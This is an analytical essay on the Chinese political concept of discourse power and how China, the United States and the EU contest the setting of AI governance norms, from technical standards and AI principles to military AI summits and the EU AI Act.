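# Discourse power and the contest over who defines global AI safety norms

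## What discourse power means and how it entered Communist Party doctrine

Discourse power (话语权, *huayuquan*) is a Chinese political term for the ability to set the words, frames and rules by which others judge and act. Chinese officials and scholars apply it mostly to states. A country has discourse power when foreign governments, newspapers and courts use its vocabulary and judge conduct by its standards. The Chinese Communist Party has treated gaining discourse power abroad as a state task since the early 2010s.

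Since 2017 Chinese writers have applied the term "discourse power" to the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and international bodies are trying to settle which AI systems are dangerous, what makes a system safe and which developers should bear legal duties. They are working towards norms, shared expectations about proper conduct that may or may not become law. Before anyone can agree on a norm, somebody has to decide which problems are discussed, in which forum and in what order, a step political scientists call agenda-setting. Many Chinese analysts hold that Western states and firms do most of the agenda-setting in AI safety and write most of the definitions, and they see the results as tools of Western advantage. Chinese writers came to see definitions this way in earlier debates over human rights, news coverage and industrial standards.

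### The two halves of the word

*Huayu* means spoken language and, in academic writing, "discourse", meaning the statements and habits of speech through which a society discusses a subject. *Quan* is ambiguous because it can stand for either of two words that sound the same, *quanli* written 权利 (a right) and *quanli* written 权力 (power), and the three-character term leaves out the character that would tell them apart. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), an entry by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, notes that several essayists in Chinese state media have remarked on the ambiguity. English translators mostly choose "discourse power" or "the right to speak", and occasionally something looser, such as "a seat at the table".

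*Huayuquan* can mean a right to speak or power over discourse. A right to speak is something others owe a speaker, and everyone can hold it at once. Power over discourse is relative, so if one country's vocabulary prevails in a negotiation, another's gives way. A diplomat who demands *huayuquan* may want a fair hearing or the upper hand, and in Chinese he need not say which. Lu Wei, who later ran China's internet regulator during its first three years, combined the two meanings in a 2010 article that DigiChina quotes. He defined national discourse power as the influence of a country's speech in the world, then gave China the job of ensuring that "every country has equal discourse power", though equal influence is much harder to picture than an equal right to speak.

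Zhang Zhizhou, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, addressed the ambiguity in 2017 in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, and favored "power". His argument, as DigiChina reports it, relied more on China's circumstances than on grammar. He wrote that China already has the freedom and legitimate channels to express itself internationally, but must strengthen its *huayu quanli*, which he spelled with the characters for power. The premise is hard to dispute, since China is a permanent member of the UN Security Council. *Why China lacks 'discourse power'*, a column in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, made the same point more harshly, saying that China has no trouble speaking out but that it is unclear whether anyone listens.

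Other readers of the Chinese literature divide along similar lines. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Glossary*, a reference work on Party terminology, agrees with Zhang on usage, because Chinese dictionaries and scholars of international affairs emphasise influence and control and say little about entitlements. DigiChina considers "right" a better fit where writers complain that the global conversation is tilted towards the West. Zhao Chunli (赵春丽), a scholar of Marxism in Beijing, keeps both meanings. In *西方社会科学学术话语权建构路径分析*, an article on how the West built its academic discourse power, Zhao treats the "right" as standing, which includes the authority to assign meanings, and the "power" as influence, which includes choosing topics and swaying the standards of judgement. Of these, choosing topics and swaying standards are the ones that recur in arguments about international rules.

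Another Chinese word with two English counterparts, *anquan* (安全), appears in the same arguments. It covers both safety, the prevention of accidents, and security, protection against adversaries. On a factory sign, it means safety around machinery. In *wangluo anquan*, the Chinese for cybersecurity, it refers mainly to protection from hackers and hostile states. A Chinese speaker can use *anquan* to discuss both a malfunctioning AI model and a foreign intelligence service, while an English-speaking negotiator has to choose between "safety" and "security."

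### Where the idea came from

Chinese authors who want a theoretical pedigree for discourse power tend to cite Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how ways of speaking about madness, crime or sex organise control over people. *中华文化视域下的新时代中国话语和叙事体系建构路径初探*, an article by Zhao Qing (赵庆) on building a Chinese "discourse and narrative system", quotes him as holding that discourse is power. It then cites another source to claim that whoever grasps discourse grasps dominance over the world order. Users of the Chinese concept kept Foucault's link between speech and power but dropped most of his theory. Foucault insisted that people exercise power in their relations with one another, and denied that anyone acquires or seizes it like a possession. In the Chinese concept, discourse power is something a state can lack, build up and win from a rival.

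The Party's concept of discourse power is closer to Marxism. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, Mao Zedong rejected the idea of a neutral public sphere in which people settle policy by rational deliberation, and held that no idea could be separated from the class interest or political programme of whoever proposed it. Present-day Party theorists make similar arguments. Cao Jianwen (曹建文), an editor on the theory desk of the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, calls the contest for discourse power essentially a contest of ideologies, and a war without gunsmoke.

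Feng Ziyi (丰子义, 2018), a philosopher at Peking University, gives a more detailed account of the mechanism in *从话语体系建设看马克思主义哲学创新*, writing about schools of Marxist philosophy rather than foreign rivals. Feng observes that what scholars talk about, and how, becomes a habit of thought and then a research paradigm that shapes and limits later work. Those who use the prevailing discourse also assess everyone else's work in its terms, and Feng locates discourse power in that ability to assess. Applied to relations between states, this explains why Chinese writers worry so much about standards and definitions, since a country that wins an argument under another's standard has still accepted that standard.

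The term "discourse power" is newer than these ideas. DigiChina dates its first appearance to the late 1990s and its rapid spread among Chinese academics to 2004–2010. It also summarises two scholars' attempts to write the term's history. A 2015 survey by the political scientist Wang Hung-jen tracked the term in Chinese academic papers from 1978 to 2012, in both the general literature and work on international politics. Usage began to rise around 2004 and 2005, when the articles mostly discussed China's entry into international society. Around 2007 and 2008, the focus shifted to soft power and how to build a "positive national image". Wang attributes the shift to a desire for recognition as an equal of the United States.

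The survey starts some twenty years before the term caught on and ends in the year Xi Jinping took over the Party, so he did not cause the rise it records. Scholars were writing about discourse power well before he made it a slogan. Wang's explanation for the rise is less certain than the timing, because several motives could explain a change of topic in journal articles, and 2007 and 2008 were eventful years for China's image in any case.

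Kejin Zhao, a scholar of international relations, starts the history much earlier than Wang does. In a 2016 article, he traces the cultural origins of discursive power to the founding of the Communist Party in 1921. He argues that the tradition gave way to "reform and opening-up" in the 1970s and returned around 2009 as a driving framework of Party strategy, once China had risen in status. Both histories can be true, because Zhao is dating the Party's preoccupation with discourse and Wang is dating the term. If Wang's account is the better guide to the present, discourse power is a fairly recent response to a lack of recognition, and the demand for it might ease as recognition comes. On Zhao's view, it is part of the Party's character, and foreign respect would change little.

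Chinese writers used the term loosely at first. *Discourse Power*, Chen's entry in the dictionary of the China Media Project, which tracks the language of the Party press, collects early examples. In 2000 a commentator in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, wrote that economic dominance had given Western culture most of the discourse power in the arts, and called for more inclusiveness. A 2003 report by the state news agency Xinhua called for Chinese carmakers to gain discourse power through their own research and development, which meant little more than having a say in the industry's direction. In 2004, after Washington launched the Arabic television channel Alhurra, the *People's Daily* used the term for America's hold on international news.

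In 2008, foreign governments and media fiercely criticised China after unrest in Tibet. According to Chen, more and more officials and communications scholars treated the human rights criticism as fundamentally a symptom of weak discourse power. Cheng Manli of Peking University wrote that April that China had to escape "the passive position of being left to judgment". She called for journalists who would channel international news in China's favour, a long-term plan for the national image, and diplomats who knew how to use discourse power.

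### Adoption by the Party

Chen writes that the term was rare in both the media and scholarship before Xi came to power in November 2012. This is hard to reconcile with the growth Wang found in scholarship, but it seems right for Party documents. The earliest official use that DigiChina could find dates from 2011, when a plenum of the Central Committee, the Party's leading body between congresses, treated discourse power as a matter of cultural policy and listed it as a way to "promote Chinese culture to the world".

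According to DigiChina, Xi first used the term at a national conference on propaganda and ideology in August 2013, where he told officials to tell China's story well and strengthen the country's discourse power internationally. He also said that the major Western media control global public opinion, and summed up the balance as 西强我弱 ("the West is strong and we are weak"). Neither the term nor the complaint appears in the official public summaries. In the English version, *Strengthen Public Communication*, Xi (2025) asks for "telling accurate and engaging stories of China and making our voice heard", and for new concepts and expressions that foreigners can understand. The Chinese news report, reprinted in South China Normal University's collection of Xi's speeches on ideology, *习近平总书记关于意识形态工作系列重要讲话汇编* (2017), is no blunter. Both texts are digests, so the omission does not discredit the quotation,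 but the quotation rests on DigiChina's account.

The same collection has a much fuller statement from 2015, when Xi addressed a conference on the Party's own schools. Summing up modern Chinese history, he said that the backward take beatings, the poor go hungry, and those who lose their voice get scolded. Generations of struggle had basically solved the beatings and the hunger, he said, but the scolding continued, and winning international discourse power was a major problem that the Party had to solve. He thought the scolding came from judging China by Western standards. If China fitted its practice to Western capitalist values and measured its development by a Western system of evaluation, anything that fell short of the Western standard would count as backward and invite attack. China would end up either trailing behind others or facing only abuse. He named Iraq, Syria and Libya as countries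 that Western values had thrown into disorder. His remedy was for China to have its own system of philosophy and social science, without which, he said, a country has no discourse power.

In 2016 the term spread into new fields. In February Xi asked the state media to raise China's international discourse power by building flagship outlets for foreign audiences. At a symposium on cybersecurity and informatisation the same year, he said that the great powers' contest over cybersecurity involved ideas and discourse power as well as technology. DigiChina attributes this remark to the media symposium, but in the university's collection it appears in the cybersecurity speech. As an example of success, he claimed that most countries had endorsed China's principle of respect for "cyber sovereignty", under which each state governs the internet on its own territory. That year he also gave China's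 social scientists the job of devising "new concepts, new categories, and a new language" (the Center for Strategic Translation's rendering) that foreigners would understand and accept and that would steer international academic debate.

Academics in quite distant fields also took up the idea. *关键词：掌控话语权的锁钥* ("Keywords: The Key to Controlling Discourse Power"; Zhou Qinqin 周勤勤, 2016) reports on a workshop about literary theory. The method described in the abstract is to revive traditional Chinese concepts, adapt Western ones to China, and give the resulting concepts new meanings for present use.

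DigiChina traces the 2016 line that later writers on technology find most convenient, "whoever sets standards has discourse power", to Wang Xiujun rather than Xi. Wang, then deputy director of the internet regulator, was speaking to the committee that drafts China's information security standards. Xi wrote about standards that September in a letter to the general assembly of the International Organization for Standardization in Beijing. Xinhua's *第39届国际标准化组织大会召开 习近平致贺信* (2016) reports that he called standards the world's "common language" and an important technical foundation of global governance. He did not mention discourse power. Two speakers on two occasions are thin evidence that China had separate messages for domestic and foreign audiences. The statements also do not conflict, since a country can see standards as a common language and still care who sets them.

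Xi used the term again at the 2017 Party congress. In May 2021, at a study session on external propaganda held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, he called for discourse power that matches China's comprehensive national power and international status. His report to the 20th Party congress in 2022 repeated the demand almost word for word, saying China would strengthen its discursive power until it is "commensurate with our composite national strength and international status", in the Center for Strategic Translation's version. A programme for a "Chinese discourse and narrative system" grew around the same phrase. Its purpose, Xi said in June 2023, is to "explain Chinese practice with Chinese theory". Kilpatrick, in *Chinese Discourse and Narrative System*, another entry in the China Media Project's dictionary, points out that a leading Chinese proponent traces this vocabulary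 to the French critic Roland Barthes.

Lu Wei had wanted equal discourse power for every country, but under the congress formula a country's voice should be "commensurate" with its strength. By that rule, China should have far more say than it does, while Laos or Uruguay should have very little. The formula also treats any gap between strength and voice as a wrong that needs correcting. *Xi's Call to 'Tell the China Story Well'*, a recent journal article, finds that China's whole effort rests on the same belief, that its voice in international affairs falls short of its growing hard power.

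### Seats, drafts and attraction

Much of what Xi asked for in these speeches is communication, meaning better stories and larger broadcasters. Wang Xiujun's remark about standards points to a different route, which Chinese writers call institutional discourse power: influence that a state holds through seats, votes and drafting roles in international bodies. A state can gain this influence without improving its image. A committee works from a draft, most members make only minor changes, and the draft's categories tend to remain in the final text. Once the body has adopted the text, governments and firms use those categories in laws and contracts without asking where they came from.

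*Chinese Discourse Power* (2022), a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, covers three institutional routes that China has taken in the digital field: working in technical standards organisations, creating new multilateral organisations, and engaging with regional ones. Chinese academics openly recommend this approach. *习近平提升中国国际话语权方略分析*, by Wang Shumin (汪树民, 2019), lists active participation in global governance among the measures by which Xi raised China's discourse power, along with the anti-corruption campaign and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure programme abroad. In *试析大国崛起中的中国话语权建构*, Wang Lu and Wu Qian (王璐 and 吴茜, 2017) of Xiamen University argued that the 2008 financial crisis had discredited the Western economic model and given China a historic chance to take the initiative in setting the rules of global governance. They also accused Western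 countries of using discourse to contain China's rise. The charge of containment recurs constantly in Chinese writing on AI.

Discourse power differs most clearly from soft power in its institutional form. Joseph Nye, the American political scientist who coined the term "soft power" around 1990, used it to mean a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction, without threats or payments. People who admire a country's films, universities or political ideals come to want some of the things it wants. Discourse power can work on people who feel no admiration. A manufacturer will still build to a technical standard even if it resents the committee that wrote it.

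The Japan Times (2021) describes China's poor image at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow, which Xi did not attend and which took place as Chinese coal consumption was surging. Yet "Ecological Civilization", a slogan closely linked to Xi, entered many climate conversations, and the paper counts this as successful agenda-setting. That may be generous, since a phrase can circulate at a conference without affecting its decisions. The case does at least show that a country's words can spread while its attraction is low.

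Sources don't always separate discourse power from soft power this clearly. Hugo Jones, writing in The Diplomat, distinguishes discourse power from general soft power and defines it as the ability to set and shape global narratives. But a 2021 *People's Daily* article on Xi's propaganda thought, cited by DigiChina, classes discourse power as a form of soft power, and Wang and Wu list strengthening soft power among the ways to build discourse power. Nye's later definitions of soft power also brought it somewhat closer to discourse power by including the framing of agendas.

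Scholars also disagree about where to look for discourse power. In a talk at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, Dylan Loh defined it as the capacity to state policy positions with authority, in public and in private, and linked its growth to diplomatic presence and resources. This can be measured by counting embassies and statements. But these counts describe only the speaker, and under a definition limited to the speaker, China would have discourse power even if no foreign official ever changed their wording in response.

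### From a definition to an interest

The concept gives its users a way of reading other people's definitions. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A definition fixes who and what it covers.
2. Coverage distributes costs and standing: those inside bear duties or blame, and those outside, or those who comply easily, gain by comparison.
3. Whoever writes the definition has interests in how costs and standing fall.
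4. So the definition serves the interests of its author.

Human rights are the model case. An international standard centred on free speech, fair trials and religious freedom applies to every state, but a one-party state with a large censorship system fails it far more visibly than a parliamentary democracy does. A standard that began with subsistence and economic growth would rank the same countries differently. Governments that fail face hostile resolutions, bad press and sometimes sanctions, while those with a good record gain the standing to judge others. China's main rivals are among the governments that press the first standard hardest. Chinese writers on discourse power, as the Center for Strategic Translation describes them, conclude that "human rights" and "universal values" are tools for legitimising American hegemony and weakening America's enemies, with no genuine moral commitment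 behind them. They cite the Soviet Union as a warning of what happens to a party that leaves the hegemon's discourse unchallenged.

The first two steps are sound. Where a definition draws its line decides who bears the burden, and people who treat definitions as technicalities tend to be those the line favours. The third step is true of nearly everyone, but it assumes that a definition has one author with one set of interests, and international texts rarely have either. *The Power of Discourse*, a legal article from Maastricht University, contrasts China's preferred view of international law, as rules for the coexistence of sovereign states, with the liberal norms that entered the law after 1945. Some of those norms entered through the UN Charter, of which China was an original signatory.

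The problem is in the fourth step, where "serves" can mean three things: that the author gains an advantage from the definition, that the author chose it for that advantage, or that it is a bad definition which others may ignore. The first three steps make an advantage likely but do not guarantee it, since states do sign up to standards that later embarrass them. The steps are also some evidence of motive, but they establish nothing about whether the definition is good. A country with modern mines may favour strict mine safety rules because they handicap its competitors, yet miners elsewhere still die for want of those rules. Similarly, when people asked in 2008 whether the authorities had mistreated people in Tibet, the answer depended on what had happened there, however good or bad Cheng Manli's advice on guiding international opinion was.

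An author's stake in the outcome still makes their word less reliable, but this matters only when they ask readers to take a claim on trust, for instance because the evidence is secret. If the reasons are public, readers can check them, and knowing about the author's stake adds nothing to what they find.

Mao's principle also applies to the people who use it. If no idea can be separated from the interests of whoever proposes it, then neither can cyber sovereignty, "Ecological Civilization" or the claim that human rights are a tool of hegemony. Xi's 2022 congress report openly links China's search for new concepts to its national interest. Someone who rejects Western definitions only because they serve Western interests has no reason, apart from loyalty, to prefer Chinese ones.

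A second weakness is that the reading can be made to fit any evidence. On this reading, Western governments that criticise China on human rights are trying to contain it, and those that soften their criticism hope to change it from within. If they excuse an ally, they are applying double standards, and if they condemn the ally too, they are pretending that their standards are universal. Because no conduct could count against the theory, none can support it. The same problem affects Western readers who see every Chinese proposal as a bid for domination and the conciliatory ones as better disguised.

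The reading can be tested if its user says beforehand what would count against it. The questions to ask are whether the definition binds its author and what the author gives up by following it, whether the drafters changed the text when others objected, and whether states or experts with opposing interests reached a similar line independently or proposed it before the rivalry began. Chinese officials often accuse Washington of double standards on human rights, a charge that bears on the first question. Anyone who accuses Washington of breaking a standard accepts that it applies to Washington, and so cannot also dismiss it as a weapon used only against China.

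## AI rules as a field of discourse power, 2017 to early 2023

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan deals mostly with research, industry and talent, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) contains only a few lines on international rules. The State Council wrote that China would actively participate in the global governance of AI, deepen cooperation on international rules, and study common problems such as "robot alienation and safety supervision". Alienation is a Marxist term for people being dominated by what they have made, so the phrase probably refers to machines that escape control. The State Council also encouraged Chinese firms to join or lead the writing of international standards, and proposed new international AI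 organisations, nine years before China founded one in Shanghai.

These lines are about cooperation, and none of them mentions discourse power. But in the plan's opening survey, the State Council listed standards and regulations among the means by which developed countries were "trying to seize the initiative" in international competition. No major government had yet passed a general law on AI, so Chinese planners were treating foreign AI rules as a form of competition when few such rules existed. They offered no evidence for this view. They also intended to write their own rules, with the first ethical norms due by 2020, the first laws by 2025 and a fuller legal system by 2030.

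### Standards

China's earliest organised effort to shape AI rules was in technical standards. These are agreed specifications for such things as what a term means, how two systems exchange data or how a laboratory tests a product. Most are voluntary until a customer or regulator insists on them. In January 2018 the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*. In a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the institute called standards the "commanding heights" of industrial competition. It thought that China and the rest of the world stood "basically on the same starting line", and that China could take those heights if it moved quickly.

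The white paper was well timed. ISO and IEC, the world's two main standards bodies, had approved a joint committee on AI, SC 42, only in October 2017, and the committee held its first full meeting in Beijing the following April. In the white paper's closing recommendations, the institute urged Chinese industry, universities and laboratories to work together on international standards and so raise the country's international discourse power.

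DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018), by Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, explains what China stood to gain from helping to set AI rules. Standards for a technology such as 5G include patented inventions, and the patent owners collect royalties from everyone who builds to the standard. Officials also wanted the prestige of a "right to speak", and they remembered that Chinese representatives had been absent when others wrote the rules of the global internet.

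The institute also made a safety argument. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), it says that AI differs from nuclear technology because it needs no expensive infrastructure. Anyone with the skills can build it anywhere, and its spread is hard to track. Because national rules differed and international standards hardly existed, the institute concluded that China should promote "a set of universal regulatory principles and standards". A few pages later, it described American, European and Japanese work on standards as an attempt to seize the technological initiative. That may well have been right, but the institute's own white paper is evidence that a government can want both safety and an advantage over other countries.

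Two years later China's influence was still modest. China Electronics News (2020), a trade newspaper, reported that the national group for AI standards had 93 full members and 164 corresponding ones, but judged China's part in writing international standards too weak. It blamed gaps in basic research and software. In a Tsinghua University count, the United States had 59 of the 100 most cited papers and China had 16, and developers around the world relied on Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. On this account, China had less to contribute, which would explain its lack of discourse power in AI even if no one had excluded it.

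### Principles from the OECD and Beijing

In May 2019 the OECD adopted principles stating that AI should benefit people, respect human rights and democratic values, and be transparent, secure and accountable. The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies and do not include China.

A month later an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued its own eight governance principles: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. The Chinese word for "safety" in the fifth, *anquan*, also means security. According to *AI governance and standardization in China*, a summary by the Norwegian research centre NorwAI, agile governance means updating the rules continuously as the technology changes and anticipating future risks, while open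 collaboration includes working towards international consensus on a governance framework, standards and norms. The Chinese text makes this collaboration conditional on full respect for each country's own principles and practices, which protects a government from having its domestic use of AI judged by a foreign standard.

Both lists include fairness, privacy, safety and accountability, but only the OECD's includes democratic values. In a later article hostile to the OECD text, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, on the global governance of AI security, Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) argue that Washington embedded American values in the principles. They wrote it for a Tsinghua University think tank where Zhu is a specialist; Su was an engineering undergraduate. As evidence, they point out that the final text matches the tone of the American AI Initiative, President Trump's executive order on AI. They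 also quote Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology officer, who welcomed the principles as a commitment by like-minded democracies to their shared values.

This reading is hard to reconcile with China's acceptance of the text. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and works by consensus, adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's and kept the reference to democratic values. *Shaping AI's Future?*, a Lancaster University paper on China's role in AI governance, quotes Xi Jinping telling G20 leaders in 2020 that China wanted special meetings to promote the implementation of these principles. If the phrase had put China at a serious disadvantage, its negotiators could have refused it. They may have thought non-binding wording would do no harm, but in that case the phrase was of little use against China.

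### The Global Partnership on AI

Chinese suspicion is better supported in the case of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts launched in June 2020 to promote responsible AI. China was not a founding member. Canada and France had led the project, and the Trump administration at first objected. According to Zhu and Su, who draw on press reports, White House officials thought that over-cautious rules would hold back innovation and that the group would duplicate the OECD's expert work. Cédric O, the French digital minister, replied that Western countries needed common rules to avoid ending up with a Chinese model in which the state uses AI to control the population.

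Washington changed its mind in 2020 and joined the partnership. According to *Shaping AI's Future?*, it did so partly because democratic principles gave it common ground with other governments against Chinese influence, for example over United Nations standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Zhu and Su write that the United States also calculated that it risked losing its dominance over AI rules within the Western camp if it stayed out, and that it could misrepresent how China uses AI if it joined. They call the partnership a new institution designed to exclude China.

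The reasons Washington gave largely support the claim of exclusion. The claim that Washington shaped these rules for its own advantage is weaker, because the United States spent the early years resisting the project for fear that it would burden American innovation. The founding members also included India, Mexico and Singapore, so "Western" is a loose description. The conduct that the democratic governments objected to was real. The United States had sanctioned Chinese AI companies in 2019 for assisting state surveillance in Xinjiang, and a text based on human rights would have counted against that surveillance whoever had proposed it.

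### Why Beijing wanted a say, and what stood in its way

*Shaping AI's Future?* gives two reasons for China's interest in global AI rules, one of them domestic. The McKinsey Global Institute had estimated that up to 100 million Chinese workers might have to change occupation by 2030. Nearly 80 percent of respondents in a Chinese survey worried about data leaks, and the security company SenseNets had reportedly exposed personal information on as many as 2.56 million people. The Communist Party bases much of its legitimacy on social stability, so it had reasons to regulate AI apart from competition with other countries.

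The external reason is that China wants the power to set norms and agendas. After the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese strategists argued over whether to keep following Deng Xiaoping's advice to "keep a low profile and never claim leadership". Under Xi, the government moved to a policy of "striving for achievement". AI suited the new policy because its rules did not exist yet, whereas changing the rules of international finance means confronting the IMF and the World Bank. The paper describes the ambition as a move from norm-taker to norm-shaper, "if not maker".

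The evidence for the domestic motive is stronger. The paper lists about a dozen Chinese laws, guides and white papers, including the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both passed in 2021. A government concerned only with its own citizens would have passed these laws too. The paper also observes that China adopted many regulatory practices from Europe and other competitors, as a country that follows others' norms would. The external motive is clearer in China's work on standards. When Chinese institutes and companies drafted a national standard for AI terminology in 2021, they noted that competitors such as the United States had already submitted their own terminology to shape global norms. SC 42 had also approved a Chinese proposal for a standard on knowledge engineering, which means building systems from structured expert knowledge.

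China still had limited room to shape AI rules. It has no seat in the G7, the Council of Europe or the OECD. The United States set up the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020 for allied militaries, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper contrasted its values with China's "21st-century surveillance state". The G20 suited Beijing best because China is a full member and governments lead the discussions, but the group has no secretariat to carry out its decisions.

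China created some of the obstacles itself. International bodies had rejected many Chinese proposals for technical standards at an early stage for poor quality, though this finding concerns technical standards in general and may not hold for AI. China's data rules also restrain companies far more than the state, so they are hard to recommend to governments whose voters worry about both.

The paper's sources run to the end of 2021, and it mentions one of China's better opportunities to shape AI rules in a footnote. Chinese experts had helped draft the recommendation on AI ethics issued by UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation. China was a member of UNESCO, and the United States at that time was not. Beijing did not issue its own full statement of international principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, until October 2023.

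### Soft rules and the Hague summit

In their 2023 article, Zhu and Su accuse developed countries of creating "soft rules" to gain an advantage and of using their dominant position to form "small circles" that exclude China. They do not define soft rules, but their examples are principles and statements of good practice that governments adopt without a treaty. No court enforces these texts, and a government can sign one without its parliament's approval. The texts still matter because governments copy them into military manuals, purchasing rules and later laws, and a state that does not sign can look irresponsible.

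The advantage could arise in two ways. An armed force that has already written its own procedures can offer them as the model without further effort, while others have to catch up. Rules about conduct also let a country keep its weapons, so a country with advanced weapons would prefer them to a ban. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in July 2022, Argentina and nine other countries published a roadmap towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States and its allies instead proposed "principles and good practices", under which a weapon is acceptable if its development and use follow the applicable rules. Zhu and Su report the allies' reasoning that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet, that humans meaningfully control the present ones, and that better technology will reduce the remaining risks.

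In February 2023, the Netherlands hosted a summit in The Hague on the responsible military use of AI. About 2,000 people from 100 countries attended, and more than 60 countries, including China, endorsed a "call to action". Because China endorsed it, the summit does not fit the description of an anti-Chinese circle. The call is not binding and does not prohibit any weapon. It encourages states to develop national frameworks for responsible military AI, which leaves each government to write its own rules and gives the Pentagon's procedures no special standing.

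What American officials did alongside the call is better evidence for Zhu and Su's argument. A Pentagon official told the summit that the department had issued six guidance documents on responsible AI, and another official presented its newly updated directive on autonomous weapons as a contribution to international norms. Washington also launched a political declaration on military AI at the summit, which it had drafted itself and invited others to endorse. Zhu and Su do not mention the declaration, though it would have been their best example. China has not endorsed it, and did not endorse the document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024.

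It is harder to establish whether the United States promoted such rules in order to gain the advantage. Zhu and Su suggest that strong powers may want to secure their technological lead before they discuss limits on equipment, and that talk of "responsible AI" helps them take the lead in norms. But they also give an innocent explanation. Experts have not settled what the terms mean or which technologies to restrict, so negotiators can agree on conduct more easily than on hardware. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had no interest in protecting an American lead, and she also supported the summit's focus on responsible behaviour. Zhu and Su concede that the US military wrote its rules before others, including its allies, because it had more technology, management experience and operational use, so some of its advantage came from having done the work first.

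The ten countries that wanted a ban have the most to lose from soft rules. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, pressed for strict arms control at the summit. A Dutch general, Onno Eichelsheim, answered that his country had to keep pace with its rivals. The call to action left both the Dutch and Chinese militaries free to do so. Zhu and Su themselves write that only major powers can develop and field advanced military AI on a large scale, and China is one of them.

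## The EU AI Act and the Brussels effect in Chinese scholarship, 2021 to 2026

The AI principles and calls to action issued up to early 2023 were not binding, but the European Union was meanwhile working on a binding law. The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, and after three years of negotiation it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as the first general law on AI. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious violations. Chinese scholars had a practical reason to study the Act, because it applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act was also harder for many of them to explain, because they saw foreign definitions as tools that strong countries use to protect their lead, and the EU had no lead in AI.

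In a 2024 article in 战略决策研究 (*Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making*), Yan Shaohua and Yang Zhao compared how the EU and the United States govern AI. The United States, they wrote, works through presidential orders, research spending and voluntary guidance, while the EU legislates first and then sets up agencies to enforce the law. They traced the difference to policy traditions, lobbying and the state of industry. They cited a 2022 ranking in which none of the world's 30 best-funded AI start-ups was in the EU. Between 2013 and 2022, private AI investment came to $248.9 billion in the United States and $36.4 billion in Germany, France, Spain and Britain combined.

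Yan and Yang argue that weak industry makes regulation easier to pass. American firms already have one large home market, so a new federal rule is mostly a cost to them. European firms work across many national markets and gain from a single rulebook, so they argue more about what it should contain than whether it should exist. Yan and Yang also describe the EU as a "normative power", meaning one that gains influence by setting norms. They think it hopes to use its market to be the first to regulate AI companies worldwide. China therefore has to compete with the United States over technology and with the EU over rules.

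But they also report that in late 2023 France and Germany fought off stricter rules for the large models that underlie chatbots, to protect their national champions, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. European governments behaved much like Washington once they had AI firms of their own.

### How a European rule travels

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the spread of EU rules through the market the name "Brussels effect" in 2012 and expanded the idea into a book in 2020. A foreign company must meet EU rules to sell in Europe, and it will follow them everywhere if that costs less than running two versions of its product. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect, and it requires no action by foreign governments. The de jure effect occurs when other countries copy EU rules into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to it, since a company that already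 bears the cost of meeting EU rules would like its local competitors to bear it too.

The usual example of the Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since 2018. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, its fines were large enough to get the attention of company boards, and multinationals often found one GDPR-style standard easier to manage than a different one in each country.

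Bradford sets five conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. **Market size.** The market is too valuable for foreign companies to give up.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** Regulators have the expertise and legal powers to find breaches and punish them.
3. **Strict rules.** The rule is demanding enough that meeting it satisfies most other countries as well.
4. **Inelastic targets.** Whatever the rule covers cannot move away to escape it. Capital can move, but consumers mostly stay where they are.
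5. **Non-divisibility.** Companies cannot cheaply keep their European business separate from the rest.

The list does not include a strong domestic industry. The GDPR spread even though Europe had no equivalent of Google or Facebook when the law took effect.

The EU meets the first condition in AI as it did in data protection, with some 450 million mostly well-off consumers. On the second, Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), legal scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, point to the Commission's record in competition law, where it fined Google nearly $10 billion over three years. It is less clear whether EU regulators can judge AI systems as well as they judge market dominance, because the technical standards they need have been late. The Act is also stricter than American federal policy. Consumers remain inelastic, but a developer can gain some leverage over regulators by threatening to hold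 a new model back from Europe for a few months.

Non-divisibility is the hardest condition to settle because the answer differs from one part of the Act to another. The Act bans a few uses of AI outright, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as hiring, schooling, welfare decisions and policing, require risk management, sound training data, record-keeping, human oversight and an assessment before sale. Chatbots and deepfakes require disclosure, and most other software faces no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on the most powerful. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations) belongs to that group.

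In *欧盟数字市场治理规则"布鲁塞尔效应"的限度与我国因应*, on the limits of the Brussels effect in digital markets, Zhao Haile (2023) of Jilin University showed that firms had responded to earlier EU digital rules by splitting off their European business, setting up separate legal entities, choosing a different governing law in their contracts and writing separate privacy policies. In the same way, a company selling software that screens job applicants can add logs and a human reviewer for its customers in Lyon and leave them out for those in Texas.

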